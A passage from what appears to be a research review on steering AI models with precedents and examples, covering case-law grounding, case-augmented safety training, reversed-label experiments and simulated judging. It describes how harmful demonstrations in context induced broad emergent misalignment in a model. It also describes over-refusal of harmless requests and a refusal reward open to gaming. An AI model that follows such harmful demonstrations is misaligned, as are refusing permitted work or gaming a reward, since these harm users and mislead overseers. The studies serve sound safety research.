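The number of wrong rulings can also depend on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose 20 complaints like the one about the teacher's dull lessons arrive along with one warning like the one about the childminder. If a complaint comes first, only the warning is decided wrongly. If the warning comes first, all 20 complaints are. In a random order, the warning has a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, so the expected number of wrong rulings is (1/21) × 20 + (20/21) × 1, or about 1.9, but there is a small chance of 20.

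The moderator might later notice that danger to a child matters, but this would help her only if the teacher's post came first. She could then distinguish the childminder's post by citing the danger, which the earlier ruling never weighed against a home address. If the childminder's post came first, she had already said that a complaint about paid work was enough. The teacher's post is also a complaint about paid work, so she would have to overrule herself to decide it differently.

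A principle from outside the rulings could prevent the problem if she had it from the start. Suppose the forum's instructions had included "Give a home address only when readers need it to avoid danger." She would have kept the childminder's post because of the danger and removed the teacher's because there was none, whichever she saw first. She would have known which feature to look for before her first ruling set a precedent based on a worse reason.

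Someone still has to choose the principle, and the forum's operator may have no special claim to do so. One suggestion is to take principles from law. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that statutes and case law already contain well-developed solutions to alignment problems, in a form machines can learn from, and could "coach" AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that alignment research has generally overlooked law. Legal sources have the advantage of coming from a public process. But they also leave some cases open, so a model that borrowed them would still need a way to decide those cases.

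A written principle also doesn't remove path dependence altogether. "Danger" has its own unclear cases, and the first ruling on a plumber who left a loose wire could decide what the word means for every later repair. But fewer cases are in dispute than before, and the same principle can be placed at the start of every conversation, which no earlier answer can be. If the model misreads the principle, though, it may make the same mistake in all of them.

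## Guiding models with collections of past cases

The forum's three rulings leave 13 of its 16 kinds of post undecided, and more rulings would reduce that number. But nobody has yet made rulings on many of the questions people ask AI systems. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for producing such rulings. This process is the case-based alignment that Caputo pairs with Sunstein's theory.

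### Building a case repository

Feng and colleagues started with legal advice, collecting 33 questions as seed cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask for legal help. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data and runs advertisements in its games asks what the company's legal strategy should cover.

In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, who considered five types of response to the seed questions:

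- a warning that the question breaks the content policy
- a refusal that recommends a professional
- general advice
- a specific answer that cites relevant laws
- a follow-up question

The experts discussed which types they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which features of the question affected their view. Feng and colleagues call these features key dimensions. In the game company example, the dimensions included where the company operates, whether any of its users are minors, and whether its advertisers also collect data. A dimension is less specific than a factor because it identifies a way cases can differ, but not which outcome the difference favours.

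GPT-4 then wrote new versions of each seed case by varying one dimension at a time. When prompted for three versions that differed in the advertisers' data collection, it wrote one where the advertisers collect nothing, one where they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public rate the five types of response to each case on how appropriate each response is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases, since GPT-4 sometimes adds details that make no sense. A case makes a poor precedent if it omits an important fact or if nobody has firm views about it.

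Comparing the ratings of these versions should show whether the advertisers' data collection matters, but GPT-4 also reworded the rest of the case, which could also have had some effect on the ratings. The company is "popular" in one version, "successful" in the next and "prominent" in the third. The public also gives ratings without reasons, so the repository lacks reasons, as the forum's original record does.

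Feng and colleagues did not test the repository with models and left that to later work. They point out that it is separate from any particular model, so developers can use it with several. Someone who finds a mistaken entry can also correct it without retraining a model.

### Case law grounding

A repository still needs a procedure for applying it to new cases. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, who also worked on the repository, developed a procedure with three steps:

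1. **Retrieve.** An embedding model converts each case into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system uses these to find the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as not applying. A case does not apply if it differs from the new one in a way that undercuts the argument for the past decision. This is the equivalent of distinguishing.
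3. **Decide.** The most common decision among the selected precedents becomes the decision in the new case. If two decisions tie, the one with the closest precedent wins. If nobody selected any precedents, the closest retrieved case settles the matter.

Suppose the forum used this procedure for the plumber's post, and the model selected two precedents, the removed post with a neighbour's home address and the surviving complaint about a plumbing firm. The precedents would be tied, with one favouring removal and the other favouring keeping the post. The plumber's post would probably be closer to the complaint about the plumbing firm, so it would stay up. That outcome would depend on how similar the texts were, and nobody would have decided that a warning to customers matters more than a home address.

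In this procedure, the language model only judges whether each past case is relevant and doesn't make the final decision. It judges each case in a separate request with no conversation history, so its judgment about one precedent can't influence its judgment about the next, which rules out self-commitment. However, the prompt includes the past decision, so the model could still be more likely to judge a precedent relevant when its outcome matches the one the model would choose. The prompt's standard for relevance is also looser than the definition of a precedent above, since the two comments only need to have "some similarities".

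Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. The first was to keep or remove comments from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. A decision counted as correct if it matched what the community's moderators had done. The second task was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5 as a particular group would. One group had seen toxic posts but had never been the target of one, and the other had also been targets. A rating counted as correct if it matched the group's average, rounded to a whole number.

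The human version involved 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers, and the automated version used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. People and the model also made decisions from written rules, either the community's published guidelines or the instructions given to the original toxicity raters. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
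|---|---|---|
| Saw toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Saw toxic posts and was a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

All the gains were statistically significant except those for r/AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tend to be lenient in doubtful cases, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. Of the significant gains, the human result for r/Coronavirus is the least certain, because it comes from a single batch of ten comments and only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

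These gains are large, but they measure agreement with the people who made the past decisions. Moderators' past decisions reflect habits that their published rules leave out, so they should predict the same moderators' other decisions better than the rules do. If a community had always removed fair criticism, this procedure would remove it too and score well. The two conditions also differed in the number of judgments the model made. With rules, it made one overall judgment, whereas with cases it made 15 narrow ones, which the system combined by majority. Some of the gain may have come from combining many judgments.

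### Binding precedents and the number of cases

In Chen and Zhang's procedure, the selected precedents are binding, meaning they determine the decision whatever the person thinks of the result. To see whether this mattered, Chen and Zhang also asked each participant to make their own final decision after looking through the precedents.

In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than rule-based ones. People apparently identified useful precedents and then departed from them in ways that made their decisions less accurate. In r/AmItheAsshole, by contrast, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones, while binding precedents brought no significant gain. The evidence for binding is therefore mixed. It is also indirect, because Chen and Zhang report tests of each version against the rules but not against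 each other.

Free decisions were tested only with people, because the precedents could not all fit into the model's context window. The study of refund and warranty requests found a pull away from recorded outcomes. Binding a model to the precedents it had selected would prevent this.

Chen and Zhang also tested retrieval windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 cases. Their detailed results show no consistent relationship between window size and accuracy, and no significant difference between neighbouring sizes, although they call larger windows beneficial in the abstract. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for people who had seen toxic posts without being targets and about five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Very small windows gave erratic results. Sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome, so even a perfect choice among them would have produced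 the wrong decision.

### Teaching a model to reason with cases

Case law grounding doesn't change the model's weights. Another approach is to use cases in training, so that the model handles new requests well without consulting a repository. OpenAI's deliberative alignment similarly trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether cases would work better than rules.

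One worry is that a model with a long list of rules will match words in a request to rules and refuse harmless requests. For example, it might refuse to help someone who asks how to "eliminate jobs" at their company because "eliminate" can suggest violence.

The first experiment changed only the prompt. In one condition, the model received requests with no safety instructions. In another, it had to reason through a long set of safety rules and cite the relevant ones. In the third, it received short, general rules, such as reflecting on social norms and the law, and some example cases. An automated judge scored how much useful information the model gave in response to harmful requests, so lower scores are better.

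| Model | No safety reasoning | Long rules | Short rules plus cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

Short rules plus cases gave every model its lowest (best) score. Long rules slightly worsened LLaMA-3-8B's score and improved the other two models' scores, but made all three less helpful on harmless requests. The LLaMA models had little room to improve because their scores started close to zero. Both kinds of prompt generally made the LLaMA models less robust to adversarial requests than they were without safety reasoning, although the smaller one became more robust after training on case-based reasoning.

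This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cases, because it also changed the length of the rules. Short rules without cases might have done just as well. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list draws the model's attention to the listed hazards and away from others, which would be a reason to shorten the list with or without cases. Testing the same short rules without cases would have helped to separate the two effects.

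They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B on three kinds of response to harmful requests. Training on bare refusals brought the harmful score to zero in both models but also made them refuse many harmless requests. Training on reasoning from detailed rules gave scores of 0.87 and 2.12, and training on reasoning from short rules plus cases gave 0.32 in both. The models trained with cases were also more helpful on harmless requests than those trained with detailed rules, though less helpful than before training. The comparison has the same confound as the first experiment.

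### Rewarding reasoned refusals

Jin and colleagues' final method, case-augmented deliberative alignment, uses reinforcement learning. The model receives 500 harmful requests, along with short rules and relevant cases, and writes out its reasoning and a response. The reward, r, depends on what it does:

- −1 if it complies with the request
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning
- 1 if it refuses after writing some reasoning

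Training adjusts the weights to increase the average value of

(r − r̄) − 0.01 × D

Here r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and subtracting it makes training less noisy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The term with D penalizes large changes, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

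The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning. Jin and colleagues considered having another model grade it but decided this was unnecessary because the reasoning was generally sound when the refusal was correct. The training requests also included no harmless ones, so a model could get the full reward by refusing everything with a perfunctory explanation, and only the penalty on D would discourage this.

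The models did not become more reluctant to help. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests they complied with on three benchmarks, and the percentage of harmless requests they answered on a fourth, XSTest, where a model might mistake the requests for dangerous ones. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on reasoning from short rules plus cases.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | HEx-PHI (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) |
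|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, original | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 88.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, imitation | 0.3 | 2.9 | 7.7 | 85.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 89.1 |
| Deepthought-8B, original | 6.2 | 13.5 | 25.8 | 88.8 |
| Deepthought-8B, imitation | 0.3 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 86.6 |
| Deepthought-8B, reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 2.6 | 9.0 | 91.2 |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation on every measure, and the models' scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But the cases probably don't explain the improvement on harmless requests, because the imitation training used them too and made the models worse at handling such requests. Jin and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In each pair, the preferred response was reasoned and the rejected one was a bare refusal.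 The models then answered 88.8 and 90.8 per cent of the harmless requests, almost as many as after reinforcement learning. Both successful methods discourage refusals without reasons.

The results therefore support training models to give reasons before they refuse, at least for these two small models. The evidence that cases are better than rules is weaker, because nobody ran the same reinforcement learning with rules alone.

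### Adding precedents to explicit rules

A cleaner test is to keep the rules fixed and add cases. Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* with GUARDEN, a system that checks whether images break safety rules. GUARDEN first splits each rule into simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", then looks for evidence of each statement in the image.

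New York's building code, for example, forbids anything that narrows an escape route. GUARDEN turns part of this rule into three conditions: an object is an obstruction, it is inside the corridor, and it is not a permitted projection. All three hold in a photograph of a window air conditioner sticking out into a corridor, so the system reports a violation.

Kim and colleagues added a component that retrieves relevant precedents when the system decides which objects and relations to look for in an image. The precedents inform this search for evidence, but the written rule still determines the verdict. They measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses violations or raises false alarms. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations.

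| Domain | Rules only | Rules plus precedents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 84.4 ± 3.5 | 85.2 ± 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Construction safety | 86.4 ± 0.1 | 88.5 ± 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Online platform content | 69.0 ± 2.6 | 70.2 ± 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Advertising | 74.9 ± 3.6 | 77.3 ± 2.3 | 2.4 |

The average rose in every domain, most in advertising and construction, where Kim and colleagues say compliance more often depends on context beyond the literal rule. Only the construction gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The advertising gain of 2.4 points could easily be chance, with three runs each.

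Improving the rules themselves sometimes helped much more. GUARDEN's version of the British rule on undisclosed advertising had omitted a condition, and restoring it raised the F1 score for that rule from 1.3 to 100. Precedents might be more useful for vague words. Kim and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the errors GUARDEN made in breaking down the advertising rules involved undefined terms such as "large" or "many". Past rulings could show what counts as too large, but Kim and colleagues did not test precedents on these errors separately.

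### Worked examples in developers' specifications

AI developers also combine principles with cases in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its models using a constitution, and OpenAI maintains a Model Spec that includes examples of compliant and non-compliant responses, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company uses these examples. Most consist of a short request, one response that follows the guidance and one that violates it. The request is often a hard one near the boundary between the two. In one example, from a section called "Assume best intentions", a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response provides the plan. The violating response begins with ethical questions about starting such a company, and a label marks it as wrong because it demands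 a moral justification.

An example like this is a precedent that includes its reason, unlike the forum's rulings. The forum's operator could include the plumber's post in the instructions with the ruling "Remove" and a note that "Keep" would be wrong because the post sends strangers to someone's home. A model could then apply that reason to posts that have nothing to do with plumbers.

OpenAI's examples give different responses to the same request, whereas Feng and colleagues change the facts of the request. The tobacco example therefore shows what a good response looks like but not which facts would change the verdict. For instance, it doesn't show what the model should do if the plan involved marketing to teenagers, though other parts of the Model Spec may settle that.

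OpenAI keeps the examples few, choosing the most informative and leaving rarer situations to larger sets of tests. Case law grounding would work poorly with so few cases, because it needs past cases close to each new one. OpenAI's examples work only if the reader can apply the principle they illustrate to new situations. According to OpenAI, a good example brings out a difficult conflict between principles, takes a clear position on it and leaves out distracting details. It can also convey a tone that is hard to describe.

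The collection changes as new problems arise. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update added examples of how to respond to users who express distress or ungrounded beliefs, and examples about loneliness and emotional closeness to the assistant. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and removed guidance written for older models that did not reason before answering.

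OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to deal with situations its writers didn't foresee. Like case law, the Spec's examples help interpret general principles. But a court decides the disputes that people bring to it, while OpenAI chooses which examples to write and can replace them in the next edition. Readers can at least see these changes, because OpenAI publishes the document.

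The examples are also written mainly for people. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants, not the details of how it trains models to produce it, so an example's presence there doesn't show that a model learned from it. To measure how closely its models follow the document, the company released a set of test prompts in March 2026, each with a marking guide. It checked each guide by writing hypothetical responses to the prompt, having people label them as compliant or not, and checking that the guide led to the same verdict. A model that passes these tests may still have learned something other than the intended principle. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

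## When examples conflict with the model's trained values

The forum's three rulings didn't determine what to do with the plumber's post, so the assistant could decide using its trained values without contradicting the moderators. Suppose instead that the operator pastes in 20 decisions, and in every one the moderators kept a post that gave a private person's home address. If the model was trained to be careful with personal information, following the examples would mean keeping the next such post, while following its training would mean removing it.

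Researchers began studying such conflicts with something simpler than values, the ordinary meanings of words.

### Random and reversed labels

In a classification task, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a film review with "positive" or "negative". *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, the largest of them OpenAI's GPT-3, on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the context. Replacing correct labels with random ones generally lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J kept 97 per cent of the benefit that examples gave it on multiple-choice questions, though its classification score fell by nearly 10 per cent.

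Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. The examples seem to have mainly shown the models what kind of text and answers the task involved, so the models must have relied on their training to choose between the answers. A model like this would judge the forum's posts in much the same way even if someone shuffled the words "Remove" and "Keep" among the past decisions.

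Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels, marking every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score zero. With 16 examples of each class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. Small models' scores fell slightly, and GPT-3's fell only to about the level of guessing.

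Both results can hold because random labels support no rule. About half of them agree with the ordinary meanings and half contradict them, so their effects largely cancel and the model's answer depends mainly on its prior. Reversed labels all support the same rule, so their effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model starts with log-odds of 4 in favour of the ordinary meanings and that each label moves them by 0.3. After 16 ordinary and 16 reversed labels, the log-odds are still 4, but 32 reversed labels bring them down to −5.6. A small model that also started at 4 but moved by only 0.1 per label would still favour the ordinary meanings after 32 reversed labels, with log-odds of 0.8. The choice of models also matters, because the largest one that Min and colleagues tested was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues count among the models that can't adopt reversed labels.

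*Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) later found a limit to the result on random labels. When the examples closely resembled the new item, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost every dataset. Reasoning from precedent usually involves such examples, since people choose past cases for their resemblance to the new one.

Training also affects how readily a model follows reversed labels. With them, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent, but that of Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning, never fell clearly below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar". Instruction tuning improved its ability to learn a mapping from examples, but strengthened its reliance on ordinary meanings even more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language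 models* (2023) describes a different kind of fine-tuning, which trains models to treat the labels in their context as arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels that instruction tuning had weakened, although the training included no reversed labels.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

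| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News stories: which topic | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Two questions: same meaning or not | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On film reviews, the model followed the reversed examples about half the time and the true meanings the other half. On pairs of questions, the model did much better with reversed examples than with none, presumably because they still showed it what the task was.

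Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't make models of this size adopt a reversed mapping, and cites an "override rate" of zero. But this rate is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible. A score near 50 per cent would also fit a model that was partway to switching and needed more examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks, so there is no fixed size below which models fail.

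Changing a model's weights through fine-tuning seems to be more reliable than giving it examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this with a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with the answers "Yes" and "No" swapped. Examples alone worked very badly. Fine-tuning did significantly better, especially when combined with examples.

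### Harmful examples with wider effects

A model learns the meaning of "negative", but that meaning is hardly a value, so tests with harmful advice come closer to the conflict in the forum. These tests build on the finding that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

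Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in the context can also produce emergent misalignment. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin's team explained this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

Liu and colleagues then tested how much the presentation of the harmful material matters. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated matters such as philosophy or the model's wishes, and had another model judge whether each response was coherent and misaligned.

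The eight answers appeared either as demonstrations of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult. The rate of misaligned responses stayed below 1 per cent with documents, and was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations for the financial advice and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten different sets of eight answers for each subject, and the gap ranged from 11 to 44 points.

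The result was similar for the 35 of the 64 questions that were unrelated to money or risk, which suggests that the model was not just giving more bad advice of the same kind. On these questions, demonstrations of financial advice led to misaligned responses 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for documents. For sports, the rates were 31.4 and 1.4 per cent.

Eight reckless answers about money could come from an assistant that is reckless only about money or from one that is reckless about everything. The examples don't distinguish between these patterns, just as the forum's rulings didn't distinguish between contact details and paid work. Gemini followed the broader pattern in nearly a third of cases, so its training still prevailed in most.

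The effect varies widely between models. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a gap of only 10.9 points for financial advice. Liu and colleagues screened other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and report no gap for several of them. A model with no gap may have resisted the harmful answers in both forms.

It is uncertain whether examples and fine-tuning produce misalignment in the same way. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on harmful datasets and measured how far each test prompt was from the training prompts in the original model's internal representations. The farther a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's response tended to be (average rank correlation of −0.73). They found no such trend when they used a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, to make a model adopt an evil persona.

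Li and colleagues didn't test harmful examples in the context, so these could resemble either case. The small difference between Gemini's results on all 64 questions and on the 35 unrelated ones suggests that the effect of examples doesn't fade quickly with distance, but Liu and colleagues sorted questions by topic and didn't measure internal distance. Presentation matters for both routes. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment after fine-tuning fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

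Long runs of harmful examples can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, according to earlier research that Liu and colleagues review.

### Precedent and sympathy in simulated judging

Legal cases can contain a different conflict, between precedent and sympathy for a party. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o handles this conflict by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The model had to decide an appeal in an international war crimes case. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. This gave them four versions of the case, so they could measure the effect of each feature separately.

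Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in the experiment, but judges had responded to sympathy and been less influenced by precedent. If each judge read one version, only about eight judges read each version, so the human results are imprecise.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and, in another attempt, by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Neither attempt worked. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary written by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

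The experimenters count this against the model. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025) quotes their argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals "unless we think that students are better judges". But the experiment has no independent measure of the right decision. Experienced judges may know when following a rule would cause an injustice, or they may be letting an irrelevant fact influence them, and their experience alone doesn't show which.

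When a model follows precedent, this could reflect deference to the practical authority of courts, or it could reflect what the model learned in training about how judges write. Written judgments cite precedent and rarely admit that the judge felt sorry for someone. Posner favours the second explanation. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), he argued that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind the decisions. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, gives a version of that story when she says she would "hold [her] nose" and follow binding law even if it created a bad precedent.

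The best evidence on this question comes from a larger follow-up, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and human participants, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while people balanced the two. The models seem to have produced the kind of decision that the instruction called for. If they had deferred to legal authority as such, they should have kept giving the rules some weight even when told to decide according to justice.

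Providing precedents also had little effect on the models in these experiments. Precedents can have little effect when the legal rule is already clear, which may explain the difference from Posner and Saran's result. In the war crimes appeal, they varied two features, one of which was agreement with precedent.

The evidence is therefore better explained by the model applying what it has learned about how judges decide than by deference to authority, but it doesn't rule out deference. A model that drops the law when told to may be deferring to the person giving the instruction. A better test would keep a precedent's text the same and change only the court it came from. A model that defers to authority should give the ruling less weight when it comes from a court whose rulings aren't binding.

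If a learned picture of how judges behave explains Posner and Saran's result, the result doesn't show context overcoming training. Training would already have made the model likely to follow precedent when acting as a judge, so training and context favoured the same decision, and neither favoured deciding the case on its sympathetic facts.

Later studies show that models can also respond to a party's situation in other settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, with human results. The models showed a smaller halo effect (one favourable impression colouring other judgments) than people did, but a stronger tendency to regard victims as more moral.

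In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional statements by defendants could backfire, and Wu suggests that jurors may take them as signs of guilt or inconsistency. The political ideology assigned to a juror also strongly affected how severe the verdict was. GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy may therefore be specific to its role as an appeal judge.

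### What tips the balance

More examples generally give the context more influence. On film reviews, one reversed example lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by over 40. But no single number of examples is enough to sway every model. Eight harmful answers had a large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a much smaller one on Grok 4.1. An operator with 20 bad rulings in the context therefore can't predict from these studies whether the model will follow them.

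The differences between models probably come partly from training, but companies' models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of training. PaLM and Flan-PaLM make a better comparison because they differ only in instruction tuning. Comparing them shows that further training can make a model less likely to follow examples that contradict what it has learned. Symbol tuning can make a model more likely to follow such examples, so the content of the further training matters as well as the amount.

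Explicit instructions had the largest effects in these experiments. When Liu and colleagues presented the reckless financial advice as documents and asked Gemini to continue in the same manner, the rate of misaligned responses rose from 0 to 68.0 per cent. When they presented the same advice as a log of an assistant's responses, the request raised the rate from 3.9 to 52.3 per cent. The request didn't have this effect when the documents were harmless.

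Instructions can also protect a model. Liu and colleagues tested a system message, an instruction from the operator, that labeled the harmful material as untrusted evidence. A human reviewer found no misaligned responses in the sample from those runs. The forum's operator could similarly tell the assistant that the 20 rulings record past practice and are not examples to follow.

Telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy had no effect in Posner and Saran's experiment, and Katz and Zamir found that similar prompts made models only somewhat less formalist. Telling a model to decide by justice instead of law had a far larger effect. It may be easier to replace the standard a model applies than to get the model to give some weight to something that standard excludes.

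There is less evidence on whether reasoning before answering makes a difference. Katz and Zamir found that requiring models to give reasons had little effect on their decisions, but a model can write reasons to justify a decision it would have made anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a reasoning model, and the harmful examples still affected it strongly, so reasoning does not guarantee resistance. A model that reasons about 20 bad rulings might notice that they expose people to strangers, or it might state the moderators' pattern more clearly and become more likely to follow it. Researchers could test which is more common by giving one model the same conflicting examples with its reasoning switched on and off.

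## How one answer shifts the answer to a different question

When the plumber's post arrives, the assistant's context contains the operator's past rulings and its own earlier "Yes" about people who trade from home. That earlier answer may change the new one, even though the two questions are different and nobody has asked the assistant to make its answers agree.

People's answers to a survey question can also depend on which question came before it. Kang (2026) examined such order effects in models' yes/no answers in *Auditing question-order effects in large language models with the qq equality*. The QQ equality, which comes from research on human surveys, holds when the probability of giving two questions the same answer (both yes or both no) doesn't depend on which question comes first. If a model gives matching answers 62 per cent of the time in one order, it should also do so 62 per cent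 of the time in the other, even if its answers to each question shift. A model that is almost certain of the same answers in both orders passes this test automatically, which is probably why the paper's subtitle mentions a "saturation caveat".

An order effect can arise in two ways. When a model is asked whether chess is a sport, the question itself may make athletics influence its next answer, regardless of how it replied, or its reply may influence the next answer. Armstrong's experiment isolates the effect of the reply.

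### Changing one word in the conversation

Armstrong used 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups (such as politicians). Each category has its own six yes/no questions. Those for activities include "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess physically demanding?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The six questions make 30 ordered pairs (6 × 5) for each entity, or 3,600 pairs in total.

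Every conversation starts with a system prompt that tells the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The first question follows, then a "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, then the second question. Armstrong ran each pair of questions once with "Yes" and once with "No", and checked that the two conversations differed in only one token. The 22 open-weight models, 19 instruction-tuned and three base, come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and range from 0.5 billion to about 72 billion parameters.

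The coupling of two questions is the log-odds of Yes to the second question after a first Yes, minus the same log-odds after a first No:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of Yes to "Is chess physically demanding?" are 0.4 after the model has apparently said that chess is a sport, and −0.8 after it has apparently said that chess isn't. The coupling is the difference, 0.4 − (−0.8) = 1.2. The model answers Yes about 60% of the time in the first case and 31% in the second. The coupling would be negative if Yes were less likely after the model had apparently said that chess is a sport than after it had apparently said that chess isn't.

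Changing the first answer moved the probability of a Yes to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the remaining one, the very small Qwen3-0.6B. These averages include many pairs where little could change, because in about two thirds of the pairs tested in the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 99 per cent when asked that question alone.

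In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, coupling was positive for fewer than half of the pairs, so a first Yes more often made a second Yes less likely than more likely. The term "self-commitment" is therefore slightly misleading if it suggests that models repeat their earlier answers.

A negative coupling also doesn't mean that a model is inconsistent. Someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason to deny that it is a vegetable, so a consistent model may show a negative coupling between those answers. It would show a positive coupling between "Are most lawyers honest?" and "Are most lawyers trustworthy?" Armstrong doesn't sort the pairs by which coupling would be consistent, so the figures measure how much one answer influences another, but not whether that influence makes the answers more coherent.

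### The commitment direction

The one-word difference between the two conversations enters the residual stream at the position of the first answer. Armstrong recorded the vector there after a Yes and after a No, and subtracted one from the other:

d_q = h(Yes; q) − h(No; q)

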